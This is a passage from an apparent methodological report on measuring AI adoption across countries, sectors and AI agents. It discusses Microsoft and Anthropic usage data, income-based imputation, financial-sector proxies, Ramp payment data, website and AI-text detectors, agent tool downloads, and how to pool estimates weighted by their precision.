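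Microsoft's rules exclude some countries for reasons that seem unrelated to AI use and others for reasons that are probably related to it. Misra and colleagues exclude economies with fewer than 2 million people, such as Guyana and Suriname. Population is observable, and a small population is no obvious reason for people to use less AI. They also exclude economies with too little traffic. A country where few people own computers sends Microsoft little traffic and probably has little AI use too, so countries excluded for low traffic may well use less AI than included countries of similar income.

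A similar threshold affects the relation between income and use. Anthropic plots Claude use against income only for countries with at least 200 conversations in its sample of a million. Burundi, with about 7 million working-age people, would supply roughly 70 conversations if its use were scaled down from India's index by the income relation described below. It would appear only if its people used Claude about three times as much as their income predicts. The poorest countries on the chart are therefore likely to be those with unusually heavy use for their income, which makes the line too flat and its predictions for absent poor countries too high.

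### Income as the predictor

Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per head. This measure compares ranks, so it shows that richer countries usually rank higher in AI use, but not how far off a prediction would be. Spain and Japan both have a GDP of about $33,600 per head, yet in the same table 39.7 percent of people use AI in Spain and 16.7 percent in Japan. Using one country's figure to fill in the other's would give an error of 23 percentage points.

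Anthropic gives a number that a monitor can plug in. Across countries, a 1 percent higher GDP per head goes with 0.7 percent more Claude use per working-age person. Economists call such a ratio an elasticity, and it turns into a prediction like this:

predicted use = use in a reference country × (income ÷ reference country's income)^0.7

A country with half the income should have 0.5^0.7, or about 0.62, of the use, and one with a tenth of the income should have about a fifth.

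The elasticity of 0.7 applies only to the places and definitions used to estimate it. Across US states, Anthropic found an elasticity of 1.8, with more scatter. At that elasticity, a place with half the income of another would have 0.29 times the use. The results of Murugan and colleagues imply an elasticity of about 1.1 across countries. They adjust incomes for local prices, which narrows the income gap between rich and poor countries, so the same gap in Claude use gives a higher elasticity. Applying 0.7 to price-adjusted incomes would therefore overestimate use in poor countries.

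Murugan and colleagues found that income alone explains 84 percent of the variation between countries in Claude use (on a logarithmic scale), but only 60 percent in Microsoft's measure of general AI use. Adding the share of workers in white-collar jobs raises these figures to 86 and 67 percent. Adding a third predictor, how far each country's occupations consist of tasks that AI could speed up, explains almost no further variation.

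In Microsoft's 2025 table, the country estimates of AI use have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If income explains 60 percent of the variance, predictions based on income would still typically be off by about 7 points, which is more than the estimated rate in much of Africa.

The predictors also have gaps, often for the same countries. Microsoft's table has no GDP figure for Eritrea, South Sudan or Venezuela. The occupational data leave out China, Canada and Saudi Arabia. Murugan and colleagues chose not to fill in those countries, but they suggest that others try using domestic surveys.

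### Splitting the countries by income

In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (January 2026), Strauss challenged the idea of one elasticity for the whole world. Using Anthropic's data, he split 114 countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a line to each.

| Countries | Elasticity of Claude use |
|---|---|
| 38 poorest | 0.76 |
| 38 in the middle | 0.44 |
| 38 richest | 0.63 |
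| All 114 | 0.69 |

The relation with income is weakest in the middle group, which includes Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Poland. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), an essay presenting the same analysis, reports that income explains only about 17 percent of the variation there.

Even that 17 percent depends on leaving out the Seychelles, a country of about 120,000 people whose recorded Claude use is many times that of any comparable country. Strauss suspects that people elsewhere route traffic through the islands. He finds that income explains only 7 percent of the variation in the middle group when the Seychelles is included, and says Anthropic should have removed it. Anthropic's January report does exclude the country from all geographic analyses because much of the traffic there was abusive, but it evidently remained in the released data. Anyone who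 fits a line to that data without plotting it first will get the distorted result.

The case against fitting a single line to all countries is weaker than it looks, because splitting countries by income lowers the fit even when one line is right for all of them. Strauss's confidence interval for the pooled elasticity, 0.61 to 0.77, implies that income explains roughly 72 percent of the variation across all 114 countries and leaves 28 percent unexplained. If incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle third of countries has only about a sixteenth of the total variance in income. Out of 100 units of total variation, income would then explain only 72 / 16 = 4.5 units in that group, while the unexplained part would stay at 28. Income would therefore explain about 14 percent of the variation within the middle third, compared with the 17 percent Strauss found.

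The lower slope is also uncertain. The regression explains 17 percent of the variation across 37 countries, which implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.1 to 0.8 for the elasticity in middle-income countries. That interval includes 0.7, so the data are consistent with a flatter relation in those countries but don't establish one.

Splitting countries by income has little effect on most predictions, because most countries without data are poor and the low-income line is close to the pooled line. A country with half its reference country's income would have 0.62 times that country's use under the pooled line, 0.59 times under the low-income line and 0.74 times under the middle-income line.

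Strauss's wider interval for the global slope, 0.33 to 0.74, has more effect. He gets it by letting the slope vary between groups and pulling the group slopes partway toward each other. For a country with a tenth of the reference country's income, predicted use is 18 to 47 percent of the reference country's, compared with 17 to 25 percent under the narrower interval. Individual countries also deviate from the line, whichever slope is right. Israel, for example, uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts.

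### One average for eight countries

Our World in Data notes that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values because Microsoft fills gaps with regional averages. Misra and colleagues calculated these averages by pooling records from the countries that lacked their own estimates, whereas ordinary donor imputation would use neighbors with good data. They grouped Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda into one region and assigned each 6.37 percent. The pool excludes Kenya and Rwanda, which have their own estimates.

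Pooling uses some evidence from the countries it fills in. But the countries with the most Microsoft users, presumably Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, dominate the pool, so Burundi's figure mostly reflects people in other countries.

Dividing the figure by internet access shows how poorly it can fit a country. The table implies that 11.6 percent of Burundians are online, so if 6.37 percent use AI, then 55 percent of those online do, compared with 46 percent in Norway. The same division gives 66 percent for Uganda, higher than for any country with its own estimate, including Singapore. Misra and colleagues include these ratios in their full table, but their chart of AI use among people online omits Burundi and Uganda because it covers only the 111 economies with their own estimates.

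Part of the 55 percent comes from mismatched denominators. The AI figure covers people aged 15 to 64, while the internet figure covers everyone, and only about half of Burundians are of working age. If all of the country's internet users were in that age group, 22 percent of the group would be online, and 29 percent of those online would be using AI. The same correction would lower the ratios for Rwanda (17 percent) and Kenya (22 percent), so Burundi's ratio would still look implausibly high next to theirs.

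Here are four ways to fill in Burundi, all using the same table:

| Method | Share of working-age Burundians using AI |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's pooled figure | 6.4% |
| Copy the figure for neighboring Rwanda | 6.1% |
| Extend an income line through the 12 sub-Saharan countries with their own estimates | 4.2% |
| Apply Rwanda's rate among people online to Burundi's internet access | 2.0% |

The last method seems the most sensible for Burundi, because people need internet access to use a chatbot and Burundi has a third of Rwanda's. Using the income line for Burundi means extrapolating far beyond its data, since the Gambia, the poorest of the 12 countries, has more than four times Burundi's income.

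A single average can also be too low for some countries. Twelve West African countries share an AI use estimate of 8.71 percent, though 69 percent of people are online in Ghana and 18 percent in Burkina Faso. In Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and the Gambia, which have their own estimates, an average of 23 percent of people online use AI. At that rate, nearly 16 percent of people in Ghana and 4 percent in Burkina Faso would use AI.

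The press often reports these averages as national findings. iAfrica lists Nigeria at 10.1 percent and Kenya at 8.7 percent for early 2026, with Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia below 8. In the 2025 table, Kenya was the only one of the five with its own estimate. If that is still true, the article compares one country's estimate with averages for groups of twelve and eight countries. Nigeria has more than half of its group's population, so its own rate may be close to the average. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Burundi or Togo, which have much smaller shares of their groups' populations.

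Errors in the averages have little effect on the world total. By Microsoft's 2025 figures, the 36 economies have about 47 million AI users, or 6 percent of the world's. If the true number were half that, the total would fall by about 3 percent.

### Blanks with political or legal causes

Microsoft's records for Russia, Iran and China are incomplete, but the table still gives a figure for each. Russia's is 7.6 percent. Argentina, Mexico, Türkiye and Kazakhstan, which have similar incomes, average 15 percent, so estimating Russia's figure from these four countries instead of its own records would roughly double it.

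The donor figure is unreliable too. Sanctions, blocked websites and domestic rivals affect how much Russian AI use Microsoft can measure, how much AI Russians use and which products they choose. Microsoft reports that DeepSeek's adoption is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Argentina doesn't face the same conditions, so its rate is a poor guide to Russian use. AIport's *AI diffusion or AI visibility*, a critique of Microsoft's report, adds that some domestic activity is recorded abroad, which lowers the local figure. This would also raise the figures of the countries where the activity is recorded, which may include donors.

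A country's own survey, where one exists, is a better source than data from any donor country. China's state survey, which is broader in scope, counted more than two and a half times as many users as Microsoft did. If the Russian records undercounted users by the same factor, Russia's rate would be about 20 percent, above the donor average. Nobody has shown that this factor applies to Russia. Without a Russian survey, a monitor can honestly report a range of about 8 to 20 percent and check whether the conclusion holds at both ends.

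Growth rates for these countries need the same caution, because where the logs cover few people, a change in who gets logged can look like growth. Microsoft ranks Iran (up 31 percent) and Russia (up 25 percent) among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

Missing data sometimes reflects almost no use. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or in the Ukrainian regions under Russian occupation, so estimates of Claude use there should be close to zero, allowing for people who get around the restriction. Filling these gaps with an elasticity of 0.7 would wrongly add millions of conversations. But an estimate of all AI use shouldn't treat these places as zero, because people there may use other systems.

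### Hiding countries that have data

A monitor can test an imputation by hiding the known figures for some countries, predicting them, and comparing the predictions with the real figures. The fits that Anthropic, Strauss, and Murugan and colleagues report measure how well a line matches the countries used to draw it, so they don't test how well it predicts countries that were left out. Microsoft's US county team did run such a test, leaving out a whole state at a time.

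Microsoft's 2025 table has enough data for a small version of this test with countries. Twelve sub-Saharan countries have their own estimates, ranging from 6.1 percent in Rwanda to 19.3 percent in South Africa. The table below shows the average error when each country's estimate is hidden in turn, and when the estimates for the four countries with the least internet access (Zambia, Rwanda, Kenya and Zimbabwe) are hidden together.

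| Method | One country hidden at a time | Four least connected hidden together |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the remaining countries | 2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Income line through the remaining countries | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Their average rate among people online × the hidden country's internet access | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |

When one country is hidden at a time, the methods look about equally accurate, and with only 12 countries the differences could easily be chance. The second test is closer to the real problem, because the countries with no data tend to be the least connected. In that test, the plain average is too high for all four countries, and its average error is more than half of their actual average of 8.1 percent. Adjusting for internet access removes most of the error, although it makes the estimate for Zambia nearly 5 points too low.

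The test measures how well each method reproduces Microsoft's estimates, not actual use. Those estimates already depend on how many people have computers, which tends to be higher where more people have internet access, so the test probably overstates the third method's accuracy.

The same exercise can check multiple imputation. If the 90 percent ranges are accurate, they should contain about nine in ten of the hidden figures. If they contain only six in ten, the imputed values vary too little, and Rubin's rule will give margins of error that are too narrow.

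A test that hides some countries' estimates and predicts them cannot detect data that are missing not at random, because every hidden country had enough traffic to get an estimate. Finding out the rate in Burundi requires a survey there. If the true rate were 2 percent, a random sample of 400 working-age people would estimate it with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 6 percent.

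## Indirect signs of use in sectors and by AI agents

Firms leave traces of their AI use even where no survey covers them. They advertise jobs, file patents, write to investors, pay invoices and download software. Any of these can serve as a proxy, but each captures only some kinds of use.

Finance is a good sector for testing the proxies because supervisors can question banks directly but still know fairly little about their use of AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports on a survey of the national authorities whose work the board coordinates. It drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority collect data on AI use in finance, but fewer than half do so every year and none more often. Their definitions of AI differ, and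 a few have none.

The board sorts possible indicators into direct and proxy ones. The direct indicators include an inventory of each firm's AI uses, sorted by activity, type of AI and importance to the business. They also include the share of institutions using AI, broken down by size and purpose. The proxies are AI-related patents, trends in AI-related jobs, and spending on technology and research. Authorities can supplement these by searching firms' public documents for discussion of AI. The board advises using several proxies together instead of relying on any one.

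### The traces of one bank

A bank might pay for chatbot subscriptions for 5,000 staff, use payment software that contains a supplier's fraud-detection model, and trade bonds with a model its own engineers built.

| Sign | Chatbot subscriptions | Fraud model in bought software | Trading model built by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | No | No | Yes |
| Patents | No | Only the supplier's | Perhaps |
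| Filings and website | Probably | Perhaps | Vaguely, if at all |
| Card and invoice spending | Yes | No, the bill says "payment software" | Only for AI services it buys |
| Software downloads | No | No | Perhaps |

The fraud model leaves the fewest traces, although payments might stop without it.

Job postings show AI that a firm builds or runs itself. A bank that advertises for machine-learning engineers is probably building a model, though the model may never be used. If the bank buys a model instead, it hires nobody, and any posting appears under the supplier's name and sector.

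Patents are a less direct sign of use, since they record inventions. The Financial Stability Board reports that the largest US banks have filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. The AI-related share of their patent applications grew for most of the decade, then leveled off over the last three years. Yet the Census Bureau's business survey showed lenders' AI use rising sharply in 2025, which a supervisor relying on patents would have missed.

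Researchers usually analyze company filings by counting AI terms, as the EU's securities regulator did with investment funds' regulatory and marketing documents. A mention can mean that a firm uses AI, sells it, hopes to use it or worries about competitors using it. The board warns that firms whose business model relies on AI may be less willing to disclose how they use it, so a fund that trades with AI could mention it less often than one that only advertises it. Total technology spending doesn't depend on what firms disclose about AI, but it also includes unrelated purchases such as laptops and other software licenses.

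### Why criticality is hard to assess

Supervisors especially want to know which AI services are critical. The Financial Stability Board calls a service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The proxies provide almost no information about which services meet this definition, and direct questions help less than one might expect.

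Criticality is hard to estimate partly because it depends on the firm. The same language model may draft marketing emails at one bank and screen payments at another, and its importance changes when a bank moves it into a new process or finds a substitute. Authorities that ask about criticality therefore mostly rely on firms' own ratings. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, firms rated about 16 percent of their third-party AI uses as highly material.

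But each firm can judge only its own position. In the same survey, the top three model providers made up 44 percent of the providers firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. If ten banks each use the same provider for something minor, each can truthfully report that nothing critical depends on it. Only an authority with all ten answers will notice that the ten services would fail together if the provider failed.

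Firms also know only part of their supply chain. A bank knows who sold it the payment software, but perhaps not whose model runs inside it or which cloud company hosts the model. Many AI suppliers are outside financial supervision, so the authorities struggle to monitor them. When firms modify a model they bought, some report it as "third-party" and others as "internally developed". The board concludes that surveys alone may not be enough, and suggests that authorities also use registers of critical services and firms' recovery plans.

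The effects of outages are a more direct sign of dependence. The board cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests some investors rely on ChatGPT when they trade, though it doesn't show which ones.

### Following the payments

Paying for AI is better evidence of use than mentioning it to investors. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and a bill-payment service, counts a business as an AI user in any month it pays for an AI product. Its software identifies these payments from sellers' names and line items on receipts and bills. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (January 2026) reports that 46.6 percent of businesses were paying for AI in December 2025. The Census Bureau's figure was 18 percent.

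The old question wording explains none of the remaining 29-point gap, because the 18 percent figure comes from the new question. Ramp's article attributes the gap to the old wording, which the Bureau dropped in November 2025.

Ramp's customer base explains more of the gap. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are typically larger than most US firms, faster growing than average and "tech-forward". They are not mainly technology companies, though. Software startups make up less than 10 percent of them, and the largest groups include professional services, health care, manufacturing and construction.

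Firm size accounts for little of the difference between Ramp's figure and the Census rate. Ramp's monthly index shows that 55.9 percent of its customers paid for AI in September 2026, as did 50.0 percent of its small customers. Counting only small customers lowers the figure by about 6 points, but the full figure is 31 points above the Census rate of 24.6 percent. Even among firms with 250 or more staff, the Census rate is only 40.7 percent, according to Willison's chart.

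A short calculation shows how strong the remaining selection would have to be to explain the whole gap. Suppose that paying for AI and using it were the same thing, and that AI-using firms were *r* times as likely as other firms to be Ramp customers. The ratio of users to non-users among Ramp's customers would then be *r* times the ratio in the whole economy. For December 2025, that gives

r = (46.6 / 53.4) ÷ (18 / 82) ≈ 4

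Some selection of this kind is almost certain, and Ramp (2025) itself calls the objection "a fair criticism". But a ratio of four to one seems high for a service whose customers include dentists' offices and churches. Some firms probably pay for AI but tell the Census Bureau they don't use it, as seems to happen when only a few staff use a chatbot.

The figures for September 2026 give an *r* of 3.9, nearly the same as nine months earlier. Ramp and the Census Bureau therefore report different levels of AI use but very similar growth. This makes Ramp's index a reasonable early sign of change, as long as its mix of customers stays stable. That mix is worth checking because Ramp's sample has grown from about 30,000 businesses in its first edition to more than 85,000.

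Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) argues that actual adoption is probably even higher than its index shows, because the index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. This is a sound point about Ramp's customers, but it would hold for all US businesses only if the missing free use outweighed the selection bias in Ramp's customer base, which nobody has shown. The FRED Blog figure of more than half of "all businesses" in September 2026 probably describes Ramp's customers too, since it matches Ramp's figure for that month and the name of the blog's illustration refers to Ramp.

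Comparisons between sectors are less reliable than the trend. In the Census survey, 27.6 percent of health care businesses used AI in early fall 2026, three points above the national rate in Kent Applied's chart. Among Ramp's customers, the health care rate is 42.5 percent, 13 points below the overall rate. One possible reason is that clinics get AI inside medical software, and the bill doesn't mention it. The rate for finance and insurance is 73.7 percent, but each firm counts once regardless of size, so a bank supervisor can't treat that as a figure for banks.

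Payments also measure how intensively firms use AI, at least in money. Among Ramp customers that pay for AI, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, while the median among the top 1 percent was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. Kharazian (2026) estimates in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

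Spending is a poor guide to growth in AI use because prices are falling. In the four weeks to October 23, 2026, customers of Ramp's token-tracking service spent 8.9 percent more on tokens but used 37.1 percent more of them.

Ramp can also break down spending by department, which separates, for example, a bank's programmers from its call center, where a sector total would count both as finance. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of classified AI spending in October 2026. Customer support accounted for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June.

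### What firms write on their websites

Archived websites usually go back further than spending records. Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, used Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored copies of web pages for years, to date AI use at more than three million firms in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. The share of firms involved with AI rose from 1 percent in 2016 to 12 percent in 2024, with faster growth after 2022.

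The classifier was Magistral Small, a language model from the French company Mistral. It processed each page separately, about six per firm per year, using a definition of AI from a European Commission expert group. It output 1 if the firm engaged in any AI-related activity and 0 if not, with a short justification. The researchers instructed it to ignore common website security services, such as puzzles that check whether a visitor is human.

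Two people checked the classifier's decisions on 967 pages. They agreed with all 480 negative answers and 428 of the 487 positive ones, so its precision (the share of its positive answers that were right) was 0.88 and its recall (the share of true cases that it found) was 1.00. Applying that precision to the 2024 figure would lower it from 12 percent to about 10.5 percent.

The perfect recall is limited evidence that the classifier finds all AI use. The checkers could see the model's answer and reasoning, which may have nudged them to agree, and they judged only whether the page showed AI use. If an accounting firm's staff use chatbots every day but its website never mentions it, the classifier and the checkers will both correctly find nothing on the page. The study reports very little AI use in accounting and legal services, where AI could in principle do much of the work. These firms may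 have been slow to adopt AI, or they may have seen no advantage in telling clients about it.

Another test compared the website figures with Eurostat's business survey, industry by industry, and found a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the method ranks industries correctly, but it doesn't show whether the estimated levels of AI use are accurate. The classifier also found AI use at 384 of 385 firms with web addresses ending in ".ai", but companies that sell AI are the easiest to detect.

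Once the classifier marks a firm as using AI, the firm stays marked in every later year, so the series can hardly fall and mistakes accumulate. If the classifier wrongly marked a different two in every thousand non-users each year, nearly 2 percent of firms would be wrongly marked after nine years.

The 12 percent also includes firms involved with AI in ways other than using it. The researchers classified only about 47 percent of the AI-involved firms in 2024 as adopters, which is between 5 and 6 percent of all firms. Others developed AI applications, did research or invested in AI companies, and a firm could have several roles. The narrower figure may be better for monitoring AI use by sector, although about 15 percent of the websites gave too little information to assign any role.

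Financial services had the second-largest rise of any industry, 17.7 percentage points over the eight years, behind information and communication. Finance also ranks second to the information sector among the sectors Ramp lists. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it fairly safe to say that finance is among the heaviest adopters.

The study also uses the skills that firms' employees list on LinkedIn to test the assumption behind using job postings, that a firm's skills indicate its involvement with AI. Firms with more AI skills were more likely to be involved with AI, but data skills such as database work were a slightly stronger predictor. Searching postings only for AI specialists would therefore miss some of the evidence.

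### Text and code that AI wrote

A website classifier finds firms that write about AI. Other methods look for text or code that AI wrote, which is evidence of use even if no one mentions it.

The simplest method is to search for labels. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 19,388 public programs that connect AI agents to other software. Stein counted a program as AI-assisted if its public records contained a note crediting an AI tool as co-author, a settings file for such a tool, a contribution from a known AI account, or a mention of an AI tool in the description of a change.

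The search found AI assistance in 28 percent of the programs. Among new programs, the share rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Stein considers these figures underestimates, because a programmer who copies code from a chatbot may leave no label. Labels can also cause overestimates, since a settings file shows that someone prepared to use an AI tool, not that the tool wrote anything. Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 69 percent of the AI-assisted programs, but a tool that labels its output will look more popular than one that doesn't. The rise to 62 percent may therefore partly reflect a change in labeling.

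Where there are no labels, researchers use statistical detectors that judge whether a passage reads like a model's output. These make mistakes in both directions, and the share they flag depends on both error rates:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose that AI wrote 10 percent of the documents in each of two countries and that a detector catches 80 percent of them. If the detector also wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written documents in the first country, it will flag 9.8 percent of all documents there. If it wrongly flags 8 percent in the second, perhaps because people there write in a more formulaic style, it will flag 15.2 percent. The second country will appear to use AI about 1.5 times as much as the first, although the true shares are equal.

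Rearranging the formula removes the error:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second country, that is (15.2 − 8) ÷ (80 − 8), which gives the correct 10 percent. This correction requires the monitor to have separate error rates for each country or sector. Documents from before ChatGPT's release can supply the false-alarm rate, because people wrote nearly all of them. The detection rate is harder to estimate, since it changes whenever a new model writes differently or people edit its drafts more heavily.

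### Counting the tools that agents use

Official surveys provide little information about agents, and Stein notes that user surveys often fail to distinguish them from ordinary chatbots. The alternative is to count the tools agents need. Agents use tools to send emails or edit files, and many developers publish such tools using a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Stein studies programs called servers, each of which packages one or more of these tools.

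Stein collected the servers from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and from Smithery, a specialized registry. The servers contained 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending money or editing a file. People who sorted samples of the tools by hand agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

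Stein measured use by downloads from two public registries where programmers get packages, and could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over 16 months, mainly because of tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Servers for software development and other IT work made up 90 percent of downloads.

A download shows that someone installed a server, but an agent may never have called it. Each new virtual machine that fetches a server adds to the count, much as repeated downloads inflate the figures for open models. But the count excludes servers that run remotely and copies that companies keep on private mirrors. Excluding private copies probably matters in finance, because if a bank checks each package once and then distributes it internally, thousands of installations may appear as one download.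 Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what firms run every day.

To calculate the 27 and 65 percent, Stein also assumes that each download of a server is a single use of every tool in it, because downloads are recorded per server. If a server has 15 tools that change files and five that read them, one download adds 15 action uses and five perception uses, even if the agent only reads files. The trend therefore shows that developers are installing servers that allow more action, but how often agents take those actions could have risen by more or less.

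Software's 90 percent share also depends on the source. On Smithery, which counts uses, including those of remote servers, IT tools made up about 80 percent. Stein's comparison with other studies shows an even wider range, using a common classification of occupations:

| What is counted | Share for computer and mathematical work |
|---|---|
| Downloads of public agent tools | 92% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 58% |
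| Use of Claude's business interface | 52% |
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | 30% |

Programmers install tools from public registries more than anyone else, so the first row probably overstates software's share of all agent activity. The last row covers a consumer product, which programmers have less reason to use for work. The true share could lie anywhere between the two figures.

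The location of use is also uncertain. About half of action-tool downloads came from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and 5 percent from China, but these shares are based on only 528 servers and a registry with mainly Western users. They also rely on internet addresses, which can place a firm in the wrong country.

This kind of monitoring has gone furthest in finance. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* describes the project as a collaboration with the Bank of England. The number of servers with payment tools rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the total number of agent tools grew 36-fold over roughly the same period. Agents therefore have many more ways to move money than before, but the increase does not show that developers are turning toward payments in particular.

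The count is also sensitive to classification errors, because payment servers are rare. Human reviewers agreed with 83 percent of the model's labels in a sample. If the model wrongly labeled only 4 percent of the other servers as having payment tools, about 740 of the 1,578 servers counted would be errors. A published payment server may also have no users. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18 percent of published tools but 4 percent of tool downloads.

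The time of day or week when tokens are used may also indicate how independently agents work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that token use by businesses on Ramp follows the same weekly pattern as their corporate card spending, steady through the working week and much lower at weekends. If agents worked around the clock without human direction, use would be spread more evenly, so Stevens concludes that people still direct most use.

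The pattern is good evidence against large numbers of agents running continuously at these firms, but weaker evidence about how closely people supervise them. An agent that a programmer starts on Tuesday morning may work alone for six hours, and a customer-service agent may be busiest on weekdays because customers are. Both would produce a weekday pattern even if nobody checked each step.

Tool counts may become less informative as agents improve. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency suggests use in finance, but one that controls a browser could be used to book a flight or approve a loan. Such general-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads in Stein's data. Agents may also write their own tools, which would not appear in public registries, so downloads could fall even as agents do more.

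## Combining several imperfect estimates

Using several methods usually produces several figures for the same country, and averaging them can be misleading. In Kenya, 97.5 percent of internet users in one survey had used an AI tool in the past month, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*, while Microsoft's AI User Share for early 2026 was 8.7 percent. The average of the two is 53 percent, which doesn't describe any group of Kenyans.

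The survey covers people who are online and willing to answer online questionnaires, while Microsoft's figure covers everyone aged 15 to 64. Microsoft's data imply that a little over a third of Kenyans are online. If 97.5 percent of internet users use AI and nobody offline does, about 36 percent of the population uses it. The share among adults would be somewhat higher, since children are less likely to be online. Even 36 percent is four times Microsoft's figure. People who take online surveys probably use AI more than other internet users, and Microsoft's method handles phones badly, so the true share could be far from both estimates.

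Headlines often ignore the difference between online adults and all adults. Condia's *Nigeria tops global AI adoption charts as usage jumps 18 points* reports that 88 percent of Nigerian adults used a chatbot in 2025. The figure comes from a survey Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google, with about 1,000 adults interviewed online in each of 21 countries, so it describes only Nigerian adults who were online.

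Reports of the same survey can disagree about what it measured. Gallup and Microsoft published results from 37 countries in September 2026. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 43 percent of people used AI daily, but *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that 57 percent had never used it. Both can be right only if nearly everyone who has tried AI uses it every day, so the 43 percent is almost certainly the share who have ever used it.

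Pooling estimates works only after the analyst has stated the estimand, converted every source to it, and given each source a range for the bias that remains, in that order. Conversion includes adjusting every source to the same date. In the countries that *How people are using GenAI chatbots* covers, average use rose from 18 to 28 percent of the population between January 2025 and January 2026. At that pace, a survey six months old would be about 5 percentage points too low.

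### Weighting each source by its precision

Suppose a monitor wants to know the share of people aged 15 to 64 in an invented country who used generative AI in June, and has three estimates already converted to that measure. A phone survey of 800 people found 18 percent. The telemetry estimate is 9 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a regression on income predicts 14 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Both standard deviations include the monitor's judgment of how large the bias might be.

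Clustering and weighting double the survey's variance relative to a simple random sample of the same size (a design effect of 2). The variance is therefore 2 × 18 × 82 / 800 = 3.7, and the standard error is 1.9 points.

Inverse-variance weighting gives each source a weight proportional to one over its variance. If the errors are independent and average zero, no other weighted average has a smaller variance.

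| Source | Estimate | Typical error | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone survey | 18% | 1.9 points | 3.7 | 80% |
| Telemetry | 9% | 6 points | 36 | 8% |
| Income regression | 14% | 5 points | 25 | 12% |
| Pooled | 16.8% | 1.7 points | 3.0 | |

The pooled figure is about 17 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for a simple average. The variance of the pooled figure is one divided by the sum of the three inverse variances.

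The pooled figure depends heavily on the bias ranges. With a million records, the sampling error of the telemetry is close to zero. A monitor who entered that error instead of 6 points would give the telemetry almost all the weight and get a pooled figure of 9 percent. If the monitor assumed the telemetry was accurate to within 2 points, the pooled figure would be 13.7 percent, with a misleadingly small error of 1.3 points.

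One way to choose a range is to compare estimates in countries that have both survey and telemetry data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that self-reported use of generative AI in the United States reached 62 percent in May 2026. That is almost double Microsoft's telemetry figure for the same quarter. Even allowing for different definitions, the gap is a good reason not to treat telemetry as accurate to within 2 points.

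### When sources share an error

The calculation above assumes that the telemetry and the regression have unrelated errors. If researchers fitted the regression to telemetry from other countries, both will miss people who have only a phone. Suppose this gives them a common error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The common error then accounts for 16 of the telemetry's variance of 36 and 16 of the regression's 25, leaving independent variances of 20 and 9.

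With the best weights for these correlated errors, the survey's weight rises from 80 to 86 percent and the pooled estimate rises to 17.2 percent, with an error of 1.8 points. The change is small because the survey already had most of the weight. Without the survey, the other two sources would give about 12 percent whether or not we account for the correlation, but the error would be 4.7 points instead of the 3.8 we would get by assuming independence.

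Ignoring a shared error does more damage when many sources share it. For example, the monitor might have ten telemetry-based estimates instead of these two, each at 10 percent and uncertain by 5 points, 4 of them shared. If the monitor treated them as independent, they would get 60 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 13.2 percent, compared with the survey's 18 percent. Because their shared error doesn't average out, they should get only 18 percent of the weight, which gives 16.6 percent.

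Leaving out phone-only users also lowers both estimates. A monitor who has some idea of the size of that error should correct for it during conversion, before pooling. Adding 4 percentage points to both estimates, for instance, would raise the pooled figure to 17.8 percent.

Agreement between sources of this kind proves little, because two estimates that are both 10 points too low will agree perfectly. In *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), web traffic, Microsoft's telemetry and Claude records all show much lower AI use in poor countries. Use is surely lower there, but all three sources could exaggerate the gap, since web traffic and Microsoft's telemetry measure phone use badly and Claude may be less popular in poor countries. All three would also miss the use of a chatbot built into a messaging app.

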